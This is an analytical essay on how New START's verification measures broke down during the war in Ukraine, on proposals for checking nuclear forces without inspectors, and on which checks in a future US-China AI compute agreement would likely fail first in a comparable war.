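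Inspections and data keep p high. When they stop, p need not fall sharply at once, because the last declaration is still recent and satellites would reveal a large build-up. Confidence then declines as the information ages. Limits can therefore outlast verification by some years and still have some value, though they are not safe. If the sceptics are right, exceeding the limits is a bad choice whatever the other side does, so p makes no difference.

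Russia's statements fit the first possibility better. In January 2024 Ryabkov said that Russia would keep to New START's levels unless further "destabilizing steps by Washington" made doing so meaningless. Putin's 2025 offer and Lavrov's February 2026 pledge were also conditional on American restraint. A government with no interest in more warheads would have less reason to attach such conditions, though it might do so to get a promise from the other side without giving anything up.

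The months since expiry have not settled whether the limits were holding the two countries back. Neither has visibly loaded large numbers of warheads, which is what the sceptics would expect. But loading that many onto missiles would take months or years, and Russia's pledge is still in place. It would suggest that the limits had restrained both countries if one sharply increased its deployed warheads and the other followed. If both stay near 1,550 for a decade without an agreement, the sceptics will have the better case.

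The limits probably survived until 2026 mainly because complying with them required little sacrifice. The treaty also helped by giving both governments a number to plan around and over a decade of evidence that the other was keeping to it.

### How much these cases can establish

The table of seven measures is weaker evidence than it appears. If three of the seven had stopped at random, the chance that they would be exactly the three that both require a new act and expose secrets is 1 in 35. But Russia ended the data exchange and the notifications with one decision on one day, and counting them as a single measure raises the chance to 1 in 15. The features were also chosen after the outcome was known, and four features make six possible pairs, any of which might have fit by chance.

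All seven measures also involve the same two governments and the same war. The two most important decisions are Russia's refusal to resume inspections in August 2022 and its suspension of the treaty in February 2023. Putin's personal views, or the advice of a few officials, could account for both. No Russian records of these decisions are public, so analysts have to infer the motives from statements Russia made partly to persuade others.

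The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that arms control was in trouble before the war. The INF, CFE and Open Skies treaties had collapsed or lost Russia's participation by the end of 2021. Some apparent effects of the invasion may therefore be the end of a longer decline.

More cases would help, but few exist. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states, and many of them have no serious verification. Baker lists over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major ones in other fields, the CFE Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Very few verified agreements have been tested by a war in which one party was arming another's enemy.

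New START's limits roughly held for three years after the last data exchange, which shows that limits can outlast inspections. The inspections of 2014 to 2020 show that a serious conflict does not always end on-site verification. These cases do not show how often a future agreement would follow the same course.

Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. The exchange continued after the two countries fought at Kargil in 1999. This is an exception to the pattern of New START, which suggests that the exchange would stop in a war because it requires a new act by each side every year and reveals the location of sensitive sites. Unlike New START's data, however, the lists identify the sites each country has promised not to attack, so both have more reason to keep sending them when war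 seems likely.

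## Proposals for checking nuclear forces without inspectors

Since Russia suspended New START, specialists have looked for ways to check nuclear forces that do not depend on Russia readmitting inspectors. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose that each state help the other's satellites see its weapons. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) describe how a state could show, without a treaty or a partner, that it is keeping to a limit. Albertson (2026), who took part in negotiating New START, proposes in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t* a binding treaty with inspections and data but no limits on numbers. Putin's 2025 offer, by contrast, kept the limits and left out verification.

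### Cooperative technical means

National technical means work without the other side's help, and New START only required each side not to interfere with them. Morić and Korda propose "cooperative technical means", under which states would help each other monitor remotely. Their interim agreement would keep New START's central limits, bring back data exchanges and notifications, and renew the promise not to interfere with satellites. It could be a treaty, or an informal arrangement that governments could join or leave without ratification.

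Under the agreement, the inspecting side would choose a launcher and a time, and the host would expose the launcher while a satellite passed overhead.

| Weapon | What satellites would count | What the host would do | What satellites could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Silos, and whether a chosen silo holds a missile | Open the silo door; announce missile loading in advance | A decoy or cover inside the silo |
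| Mobile launchers | Launchers at their bases | Mark them with codes or symbols and bring them into view | Launchers on patrol |
| Submarines | Boats in port, and whether their tubes hold missiles | Open the hatches in port; bring boats from underground bases into view before they sail | Boats at sea |
| Bombers | Aircraft at each base, by type | Paint a code on the wings or fuselage | Bombs and cruise missiles in nearby stores |

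Counting silos is the easiest part of checking nuclear forces without inspectors. Builders dug out about 1,100 cubic metres of earth for each American Minuteman silo, which left a large pile beside the site. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026) recounts how outside researchers found 320 new silos in China in 2021.

Seeing inside a silo or launch tube is harder. Commercial satellite images have a resolution of about 30 cm, and it is not yet known whether they can reliably show if an open silo holds a missile. In one image of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or water seals. American military satellites produce sharper images. A classified picture that Trump posted in 2019 revealed a resolution of at least 10 cm. The host country could help by lighting the silo, painting the missile's cover in a distinctive colour or putting radar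 reflectors in empty silos.

Warheads are the hardest to count, and Morić and Korda suggest two solutions. A country could remove the cover from a chosen missile's front section while a satellite passed overhead, so that analysts could count the reentry vehicles. Analysts could not tell warheads from decoys, so the count would only set an upper limit. Alternatively, the two sides could agree to count a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile. If they counted four on a missile that could carry six, a country could add two to each without changing its official total. Counting the most that each missile could carry would remove that loophole, but both countries would then be far above New START's limit of 1,550 and would need a new one.

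Satellite checks need no travelling teams, so Morić and Korda expect the two sides could agree to more of them each year. If 5 per cent of a country's missiles carried undeclared warheads, tripling New START's ten checks a year would raise the chance of finding such a missile within a year from 40 to 79 per cent, provided satellites were as accurate as inspectors. Crews would still have to open 30 missiles a year.

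Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, argued that a future agreement would need stricter verification than New START, especially if it included China and small, mobile weapons that are easy to hide.

Morić and Korda respond to such demands by arguing that no system detects all cheating, and that New START's number of inspections was a political choice that governments can revise. They also cite the State Department's finding that Russia did not greatly exceed the limits in 2024, though this supports their case only on large violations. They claim their measures could match New START's transparency, but concede that the chance of detecting cheating would be lower at first.

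### Demonstrative verification

States have sometimes limited their weapons through parallel promises without a treaty. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow each pledged to remove nuclear weapons from surface ships, with no provision for checking. Patton and Podvig write that outsiders can be certain the United States did so, because its military planning is open, but that they are less sure about Russia. Under what Patton and Podvig call demonstrative verification, a state would publish a procedure for proving its compliance and then follow it, using tools that anyone can check.

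Their main example is a state that promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos, leaving at least 200 empty. Every six months it would show that one of the empty silos really was empty:

1. The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret, numbered list of 200 empty silos and adds a long random number to each line. It runs each line through a hash function, which turns text into a code that nobody can feasibly turn back, and publishes the 200 codes. The state can no longer change the list without changing the codes.
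3. The day before the demonstration, a public source of random numbers selects two lines. One possible source is a service at the University of Chile that draws on earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport. In the paper's worked example, it selects lines 138 and 142.
4. The state reveals those two lines, which name silos D-96 and E-15. Anyone can run the lines through the hash function and compare the results with the published codes.
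5. The last digit of the random number selects one of the two, D-96, and the state opens it the next day.

Satellites could photograph the open silo, or the state could broadcast the opening live. The camera crew would film continuously from a recognisable place, such as the garrison, to the silo, or paint a pattern beside the silo that satellites could find later. A radio playing in the background would show that the broadcast was live. For some types of silo, leaving the cover open for a long time might be enough to show that it is empty, since a state would be very unlikely to leave a missile exposed to the weather.

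Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles, so that only 150 silos are empty. If it puts 50 loaded silos on its list, each demonstration has a 25 per cent chance of picking a loaded silo, and four demonstrations over two years have a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one. The state could instead unload 50 missiles before every demonstration and reload them afterwards. Patton and Podvig point out that this would take 100 operations every six months, which other countries would probably notice.

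The state could also list 50 of its empty silos twice. Patton and Podvig propose drawing two lines to catch such duplicates, since both might name the same silo, but the chance of that is only 1 in 400 at each draw. If the list stayed the same for ten years, outsiders could compare all the revealed lines and would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding a repeat. However, the procedure lets the state issue a new list whenever it wants to move missiles, which would make such comparisons useless.

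The one-day gap before the demonstration is another weakness. Patton and Podvig say it is too short to remove a missile, but they estimate that removing the front section takes several hours and removing the missile itself takes several more. Morić and Korda cite an estimate of about 12 hours to load a Russian SS-18. A crew might therefore empty the chosen silo in time, although satellites could spot the heavy equipment. Drawing the lines an hour or two beforehand would be safer.

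The procedure would reveal little about the state's forces. Patton and Podvig calculate that it would disclose 20 empty silos in ten years, but the number could reach 40 because the state reveals two lines each time. China could use a similar method to show that most of the roughly 350 new silos it had built by 2025 are empty. Independent experts thought it had loaded only around 30.

Patton and Podvig also suggest that a state could put barriers in front of the bunkers where it stores warheads. If radar satellites showed that nobody had moved the barriers, other countries would know that the warheads were still inside. This could be useful in a crisis because Russia keeps all its nuclear weapons, apart from the warheads on its long-range missiles, in a small number of storage sites. Researchers have not yet established whether satellites can detect that someone has moved a small object and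 put it back. Patton and Podvig propose testing this with metal reflectors, barrels and traffic barriers.

Proponents of demonstrative verification acknowledge that it cannot replace treaties, and that other governments can dispute the evidence when the state providing it controls what they see. In January 2019, for example, Russia showed the disputed 9M729 missile to foreign military attachés, but the United States still left the INF Treaty.

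### A treaty on inspections and information

Albertson thinks the main purpose of a new US-Russian treaty should be to prevent each side from misjudging the other's forces and wasting money as a result. His treaty would include data exchanges, notifications, inspections and meetings of a body like the BCC. The data would cover each country's whole nuclear arsenal, including the shorter-range weapons that New START left out. Inspectors would check the declarations by visiting warhead stores, which New START did not allow.

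Numerical limits would be "either wholly unnecessary" or higher than New START's. Albertson expects limits to be the main obstacle in negotiations and wants the United States to be free to respond to China's growing arsenal. The treaty would last five years, with an option for five more. The United States could withdraw if China's arsenal grew, and Russia if American missile defences expanded.

He also proposes a less detailed agreement among the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France on sharing information and allowing limited access. Russia has long wanted Britain and France included, so he expects only China to refuse. If neither Russia nor China wants to negotiate, he advises Washington to concentrate on strengthening its own forces.

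Albertson criticizes the arms control community's recent search for new approaches, arguing that 15 years of proposals for lower numbers, more countries and new technologies have produced little. He says he is not calling for "new, more intrusive, or more technology-dependent verification measures", but inspections of warhead stores would be more intrusive than anything in New START. His criticism applies only partly to Morić and Korda, whose proposal relies on new technology but would keep the existing limits and could start with two countries.

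A treaty without limits would avoid disputes like the one over Russia's warhead total in 2024, because a few extra warheads would not be a violation and inspectors would only have to check whether Russia's declarations were accurate. However, it would not provide the American restraint that Putin sought in 2025. Russia would mainly gain information about American forces, much of which Washington already publishes. Albertson admits that Moscow and Beijing might not accept his proposals soon.

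### How the proposals fit the wartime record

During the war, Russia stopped the New START measures that required repeated action and revealed information about its forces. Each proposal shares some of these weaknesses.

| Proposal | Does it need repeated cooperation? | Can one side switch it off? | Does it expose forces to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative technical means | Yes, from both sides | Yes, but satellites could still watch from outside | Yes, mainly bombers and mobile launchers |
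| Demonstrative verification | Only from the state making the promise | Yes, by skipping a demonstration | Very little, if it shows only empty silos |
| Treaty on inspections and information | Yes, from both sides | Yes, as Russia did with New START | Yes, including warhead stores |

Cooperative technical means would have removed the objections Russia raised in August 2022 about flights and visas. They would probably have failed in February 2023, when Russia stopped sending data and notifications, because the agreement Morić and Korda propose would depend on both. Russia would also have had to decide each time whether to open a silo on request, so it could have refused as easily as it refused inspections.

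Morić and Korda argue that the risk of exposure would be small because satellites see little detail, the two sides could arrange times secretly and the host could limit what it showed. This is convincing for silos, whose locations have long been known, but less so for bombers, because Ukrainian drones destroyed several at Russian air bases in June 2025. After such an attack, a government might want to move or shelter its aircraft, but the agreement would require it to keep them visible. Mobile launchers also depend on being hard to find, although the host could cover their markings when they left the base.

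If Russia stopped cooperating, the United States would have roughly the information it had from 2023 to 2026, provided Russia did not interfere with American satellites. The ban on such interference has lapsed, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* warned it would. The two governments could renew the ban separately. It would be more likely to last through a war than the rest of the proposal because it would require no regular exchanges and reveal nothing that satellites cannot already see, but Russia would have to accept limits on how it uses its Peresvet lasers.

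Demonstrative verification is the least vulnerable to a breakdown in relations, because a state can carry it out even if its rival refuses to talk. But the silo procedure would not have answered Washington's main question about Russia, which concerned warheads rather than launchers. Showing that some silos were empty would not have revealed how many warheads were on the missiles in the others.

Patton and Podvig's simpler suggestion, that the states resume publishing their totals separately or together, would have been more relevant. Russia could have followed the American example of May 2023, or published its warhead total when Putin offered in 2025 to keep the limits. The figure would have been unverified, but American analysts could have compared it with their intelligence. Even publishing alone requires a government that wants to reassure others, and Russia showed little sign of this.

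Albertson's treaty would consist almost entirely of measures that Russia has stopped carrying out. Russia also abandoned most of the Vienna Document, the closest existing example of transparency without limits. Making the treaty legally binding might not help, since New START was binding too. Inspections of warhead stores would be especially hard for Russia to accept while Ukraine is attacking its strategic bases. The treaty would be more realistic after the war is settled, since New START inspections continued during the smaller conflict that began in 2014.

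Governments could combine the proposals. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, argued that remote monitoring could complement inspections, making verification more robust and less intrusive. Morić and Korda likewise hope that satellite checks would build enough trust for inspectors to return. Patton and Podvig want to start with a trial in a real silo, possibly one of the 50 that the United States keeps empty. A trial there would need only Washington's permission and would show whether satellites can tell an empty silo from a loaded one.

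## What the sequence predicts for AI agreements

Even proposals for checking nuclear forces without inspectors depend on governments being willing to cooperate. During the war in Ukraine, Russia stopped the measures that both required repeated action and revealed something about its forces, and it kept most of the others. Researchers have proposed similar measures for AI agreements. The nuclear record suggests which of them would stop first in a comparable war, but differences between AI and nuclear weapons weaken part of the prediction.

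### What counts as a comparable war

Since 2022, the United States has armed Ukraine against Russia without fighting Russia directly. For an AI agreement between the United States and China, the most obvious comparable case would be a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which the United States sent weapons but kept its own forces out. China has already linked Taiwan to arms control in peacetime. After it suspended nuclear talks in 2024, its Foreign Ministry said that the United States "must respect China's core interests" if it wanted dialogue, the Federation of American Scientists reports.

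Russia closed its sites to inspectors during its war on Ukraine, while the United States, which was arming Ukraine, wanted inspections to continue. A government at war has more to fear from foreign inspectors, and refusing them lets it put pressure on its enemy's supplier without attacking it. In a war over Taiwan, China would therefore probably stop cooperating first, and the United States would probably follow within months, as it did in 2023.

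A direct war between the parties would threaten every measure at once. Neither side would want to send the other an up-to-date list of data centres and their power supplies, because it could be used to choose targets. Each might try to blind the other's satellites. A cap on training compute would probably fail early too, because both governments would want any military advantage a larger model might bring.

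India and Pakistan are a partial exception. They kept exchanging lists of nuclear facilities after fighting each other in 1999 because they had promised not to attack those facilities. Parties to an AI agreement could make the same promise about declared data centres, but it would be hard to keep for centres that are also used for military work.

### AI agreements in late 2026

No public agreement gives one state the right to inspect another's AI data centres, and none limits training compute. Governments have so far held talks, made pledges and planned a communication channel, mostly between the United States and China.

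Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. Officials held the first session that September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After another summit the same month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, that would next meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), to speed up work on military crisis communications.

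The incident channel resembles the 1988 agreement on missile launch notices, which has stayed in force during the war in Ukraine. Both involve messages about single events, and neither requires foreign inspections. But the 1988 agreement specifies which launches each side must announce and how far in advance. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which AI incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Without rules on both points, a government could stay silent about an incident and still comply with the agreement.

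In November the two presidents also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

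On 11 November the South China Morning Post reported that Russian, Chinese and American negotiators were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) reports that the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons had largely dropped off the agenda, and that the teams were concentrating on AI in nuclear command. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) reports that Peskov said Russia was also ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda.

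The talks have not produced a published commitment by the three countries. The declaration their leaders issued in Shenzhen eight days later has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, and none mentions AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). If the newspaper's unnamed sources were right about the agenda, Russia was willing to discuss a nuclear subject separately from Ukraine, which it had refused to do in 2023. A pledge about AI would have required little of Russia.

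Other governments would find such a pledge almost impossible to verify. They would have to examine the software and procedures of a nuclear command system, which are among a state's best-guarded secrets, and the operators could change them the day after an inspection. After 2023, the United States could still use satellites to rule out a large Russian violation of New START's warhead limit, but satellites cannot show whether an officer or a program recommends a launch.

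Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain wants the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, to adopt the compact, and it holds the group's presidency in 2027. If each country's own experts did the safety checks at home, a war would give governments little reason to stop the checking, but the results would reassure other governments only if they trusted those experts.

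### The checks that researchers have proposed

Daley bases his argument on a hypothetical agreement that combines most of the proposed checks. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on specified chips, and every such run would have to be monitored. National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would receive some of these records, compare them with each side's inventory of chips and ask for access to a site if it found signs of a breach. Runs of any size would remain legal. The purpose would be to warn each side of what the other was building.

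The cryptography that protects online payments could let chips prove how operators had used them without revealing the details of the training. Baker concludes that a system built around such mechanisms would still require inspectors to visit data centres, to confirm that the mechanisms were in place and that nobody had tampered with them.

The table scores these checks on the four features used earlier for the nuclear measures. It assumes an agreement between two states.

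| Check | Needs foreigners on home soil | Needs a new act by each side every time | Exposes secrets | Shared among many states | Nearest nuclear measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes, potentially more than any other check | No | On-site inspections |
| Declared training runs | No | Yes, before each large run | Yes, a developer's timetable and scale | No | Notifications |
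| Chip registers | No | Yes, at each update | Yes, a country's computing capacity | No | Data exchange |
| Chips' reports on their own use | Occasionally, to examine the hardware | No, if automatic | Depends on the design | Only if the parties choose to | Test ban monitoring stations |
| Satellite and power monitoring | No | No | Yes, whatever is visible from outside | No | Satellites |
| Cap on training compute | No | No | No | No | Warhead limits |

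A chip register and a declared run can be checked against each other with simple arithmetic. The computation in a run is roughly:

number of chips × operations per chip per second × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40 per cent of that speed on average. In 90 days the site could carry out about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the state declared a run of 10²⁶ operations at the site and nothing else, the secretariat could ask what the chips did for the other two months.

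Satellites could help check the register. If the site's power lines and cooling equipment suggested that it drew 150 megawatts, and each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the site could run about 100,000 chips. These figures are illustrative. The estimate would give an upper limit on training but would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions.

### The order in which the checks would stop

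Visits to data centres would probably stop first. They need visas, flights and escorts, so a government could refuse them by citing travel problems, as Russia did in August 2022. They also bring an adversary's experts into buildings that may serve the host country's military. If a pandemic or a dispute over procedures had already interrupted the visits, the government would only have to decline to restart them.

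Chip registers and declarations of training runs would probably stop next, and at the same time, because a government could end both with one announcement, as Russia did with its data exchange and notifications on 28 February 2023. The chip register might be more sensitive for China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. Bessent said a few days later that Chinese companies had ordered few of the chips they could still buy and that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own, AsiaOne reported. Washington could use an accurate Chinese register to check whether he was right and how well the controls were working.

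Chips' reports on their own use are the hardest to place in the sequence. Once the reporting system was installed, reports could continue without a new decision each time, like data from the test ban's monitoring stations. But they might show when a military programme was training a model, while seismic data reveal little about a state's military. Several of the test ban's Russian stations stopped sending data in 2019, when air samples threatened to expose a secret missile.

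A two-party AI agreement would lack two protections that the nuclear test ban's monitoring network has, many recipients for its data and stations in other countries. If China switched off its chips' reports, nothing outside China would record the same information. The parties could discourage withdrawal by sending the reports to many countries, but each extra recipient would increase the risk of a leak. A joint secretariat would reduce that risk by publishing only whether the parties were complying.

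If the reports did continue, other governments would trust them less as time passed without visits, because inspectors could no longer check whether someone had altered the hardware or moved chips to an undeclared site.

Satellites would almost certainly keep working in a comparable war, since they don't need any government's permission. After the other checks had stopped, each side would still have an estimate of the other's large data centres and their power supplies.

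New START left both governments with a numerical limit to plan around after verification ended. A warning agreement like the one Daley describes has no such limit. Its main obligation is to make declarations, which a war would probably stop, leaving nothing else in force. A cap could survive longer on paper, depending on how much it restrained the parties.

### Why better monitoring could make agreement harder

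Most proposals for AI verification assume that better technology will make agreement easier. Daley argues that it can also do the opposite. His case rests on four steps, each of which leads to the next:

1. A government worries that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, the other side is less certain that it is complying.
3. Politicians and officials who oppose the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks.
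4. Stricter checks reveal more, which increases the original worry about spying.

AI speeds this up, according to Daley, because software that can detect a forbidden training run in records can also infer other things from them. A series of harmless reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Even narrow reports could reveal when a government was mobilising if they were combined with satellite images, hiring and publications. The other side could also store the data and analyse them years later with better systems.

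An improvement in monitoring could make an agreement impossible. Suppose one government needs at least ten visits a year to feel sure of the other's compliance, and the other is willing to accept up to twelve. They can agree on ten, eleven or twelve. Then better analysis lets inspectors learn more from each visit, so the first government needs only six. But each visit now also exposes more, so the other will accept only five, and there is no number they can both accept. With different figures, the same improvement could as easily have widened the range. Whether better monitoring helps depends on whether it improves the evidence of compliance more than it improves spying.

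Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means designing the reporting system to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected state check what the other side had collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but accepts that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile government. He also recommends that the two countries' experts test candidate systems together before negotiating positions harden, as an international group of seismologists did for two decades before the nuclear test ban. He expects both steps to slow the cycle but not end it.

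The history of New START supports the first part of Daley's argument better than the last. In 2023 Russia said that inspections could help Ukraine attack its bases, and it stopped sharing its data. But the resulting uncertainty did not lead Washington to leave the treaty or insist on stricter checks. The Biden administration settled for ruling out a large violation. Opponents in Congress did cite the lack of verification, as Daley would expect, but they did not get their way. His cycle is therefore a risk that depends on how strong the opponents are and how much a small violation matters.

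A comparable war would worsen the first step of the cycle. A government fighting an opponent armed by the other party to the agreement would have much more reason to fear what its data could reveal, including data it had shared before the war. Some governments might foresee this and refuse to share detailed records even in peacetime.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Much of the world's advanced AI computing belongs to private companies, which also own secret training methods that inspectors might see. The Russian and American governments could order their officers to open missile silos, but a government would need domestic law to make AI companies cooperate. The companies could also oppose an agreement for commercial reasons long before any war.

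Experience with other weapons is mixed. International inspectors already visit civilian nuclear plants, and Baker finds that negotiators had to deal with concerns about commercial secrets, costs and competitiveness. But the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality. Daley cites research by Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe comparing missiles with biotechnology. Missile silos are easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places large AI data centres between the two, because they are easy to find but the same chips can do civilian and military work.

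**Models can be copied.** New START's inspectors counted objects that could be in only one place, and a state that exceeded the limit could return to it by unloading warheads. Once a forbidden model exists, a state can store copies anywhere, and nobody could confirm that it had deleted them all. Daley says that a monitor that detected a training run only after it had finished would provide information but no warning. He therefore wants chips to report during training, with a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

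Because AI models can be copied, verification is also more likely to stop before the cap does. Countermeasures have to be reversible, and a state can resume sending declarations but cannot untrain a model. A government that wanted to retaliate lawfully would therefore have more reason to withhold data than to break the cap.

**Algorithms improve out of sight.** A cap on training compute loosens as developers learn to get more from each operation, whereas a cap on warheads keeps roughly the same meaning from one decade to the next. If the computation needed for a given result halved each year, a training run at the cap three years after signing would match one eight times as large at signing. Daley adds that models can gain abilities by using more computation when they answer questions, without a new training run.

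The parties could lower the cap as training methods improved, but they would need a joint body to agree on each change. New START's equivalent body stopped meeting more than a year before the data exchange ended, so in a comparable war the cap would probably stay at its last agreed level. Both governments could then comply with it while training increasingly capable models.

The United States and Russia could each destroy the other regardless of exact warhead numbers, so a small secret advantage mattered little. But an AI developer might gain a lasting military or economic advantage by being first. Daley says that a government that expected this and was ahead would have no reason to join even a warning agreement.

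In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement fails even with perfect detection if λG is larger than S, where λ is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in a given period, G is the gain from success and S is the value of keeping the agreement. If λ is 20 per cent, the agreement fails when G is more than five times S, and if λ is 50 per cent, it fails when G is more than twice S.

Both λ and G could be higher for AI than for warheads. The illustrative site with 100,000 chips would need only 29 days to carry out 10²⁶ operations, whereas loading extra warheads onto the American submarine fleet would take many months. If governments came to believe that a lead of a few months was decisive, no amount of monitoring would make the agreement stable. Experts disagree about whether such a lead is likely. If rivals can catch up within a year, which is faster than they did with most nuclear technology,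 G is smaller and the nuclear comparison becomes more useful.

The strongest reply to these objections is that large training runs are hard to hide in some respects. They need thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of power and cooling, and a supply chain that depends on a few companies. A government could hide extra warheads inside a closed silo, but would find it harder to hide the construction of a large data centre. But it could spread a run over many smaller sites or rent computing in a third country, so Daley says a working system would need the cooperation of other states that host chips.

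Baker is more optimistic than Daley about the remaining problems. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, which were at least as sensitive as data centres. He also finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems developed from a weaker one, so governments could start with a limited system and expand it. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of chip-based verification would be no worse than those that negotiators overcame for nuclear weapons.

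Baker's conclusion is about whether governments could agree on verification and make it work. It does not establish that a verification system would last through a war. One of his successful examples was New START, which Russia suspended the same year he published.

### How quickly a declaration goes out of date

After New START's last data exchange, both governments could still make use of the old figures because warhead numbers change slowly. Training compute grows much faster. If it grows g-fold a year, a declaration that is m months old is out by a factor of about:

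g^(m/12)

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Growth may have changed since and could be slower in a country short of chips, so the table gives several rates.

| Growth per year | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.06 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
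| 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.7 | 3 | 27 |
| 4-fold | 1.12 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 5-fold | 1.14 | 2.2 | 5 | 125 |

Russia's last New START declaration described its forces on 1 September 2022, so it was 41 months old when the treaty expired. By then, outside analysts' figures implied about 1,650 Russian warheads under the treaty's counting rules, 6.5 per cent more than the declared 1,549, though much of that difference may be error in the estimates. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it would exceed a declared figure by 6.5 per cent after about 17 days and be about 114 times that figure after 41 months.

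The physical work of adding warheads also gave each government time to react. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that loading every available warhead could nearly double both arsenals. It also estimates that loading American submarines would take many months and that refilling the 50 empty American silos would probably take several years. Only bombers could take on weapons faster, and almost none of those weapons counted towards New START's limit. By contrast, at fourfold annual growth, the largest AI training runs double in size every six months without any government deciding to break out of an agreement.

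These factors describe the average trend. A country might train nothing larger for a year, then carry out a run ten times the size of its last one. Satellite images would reveal some of the growth, because new data centres take time to build. They could show that a country's total capacity had doubled, but not how much of it the country had used to train a single model.

The difference in speed affects which checks an AI agreement would need. Exchanging data every six months worked for warheads, but with fourfold annual growth the figures would be off by a factor of two just before each update. Keeping the error below 10 per cent would require an update about every 25 days. The parties would therefore rely more on frequent declarations, which a war would probably stop.

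Limits in an AI agreement would probably outlast verification, but the gap could be months rather than years. New START's warhead limits held for about three years after the last data exchange, mainly because complying with them took little effort. A fixed cap on training compute would restrain developers more each year as they came to want larger runs, although better algorithms would offset some of this. Without fresh declarations, each government would have to guess whether the other had already exceeded the cap.

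### How well supported the predictions are

| Prediction for a comparable war | Support in the nuclear record | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre visits stop before any other check | Fairly strong. Russia refused New START and Vienna Document inspections | Visits that continue after the parties have stopped sending declarations |
| Declared runs and chip registers stop together | Moderate. One Russian decision ended the equivalent measures | One of them continuing for a year after the other ends |
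| Satellite monitoring continues | Strong. It continued throughout the war in Ukraine | A party blinding or attacking the other's satellites |
| Chips' reports outlast declarations | Weak. It rests on the test ban stations, which reveal far less | Operators switching the reports off on the day declarations stop |
| A compute cap outlasts the checks by years | Weak. Warhead numbers barely grew, while training compute grows several-fold a year | A party openly exceeding the cap within months of the last declaration |

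The first prediction applies to a war on the scale of the one that began in 2022. American inspectors kept visiting Russian bases for six years after Russia annexed Crimea, even though the United States was aiding Ukraine. A smaller war over Taiwan's outlying islands, for example, might not stop an established inspection system.

These predictions rest mainly on how two governments behaved during one war, and Russia made most of the decisions. China might behave differently, since it has no record of hosting inspectors under a treaty like New START. Companies such as the large cloud providers would also influence the American response more than companies did with nuclear weapons.

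Some evidence could come without a war. The US-China dialogue on AI has already continued through one dispute, since Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect it, but the pledge required neither side to disclose anything. A large American arms sale to Taiwan would be a harder test, because a similar sale contributed to the end of the nuclear talks in 2024. If China kept attending the dialogue and using the incident channel after such a sale, that would suggest it was treating AI separately from Taiwan. If it suspended both, negotiators would have reason to expect it to suspend any inspections they later agreed on.
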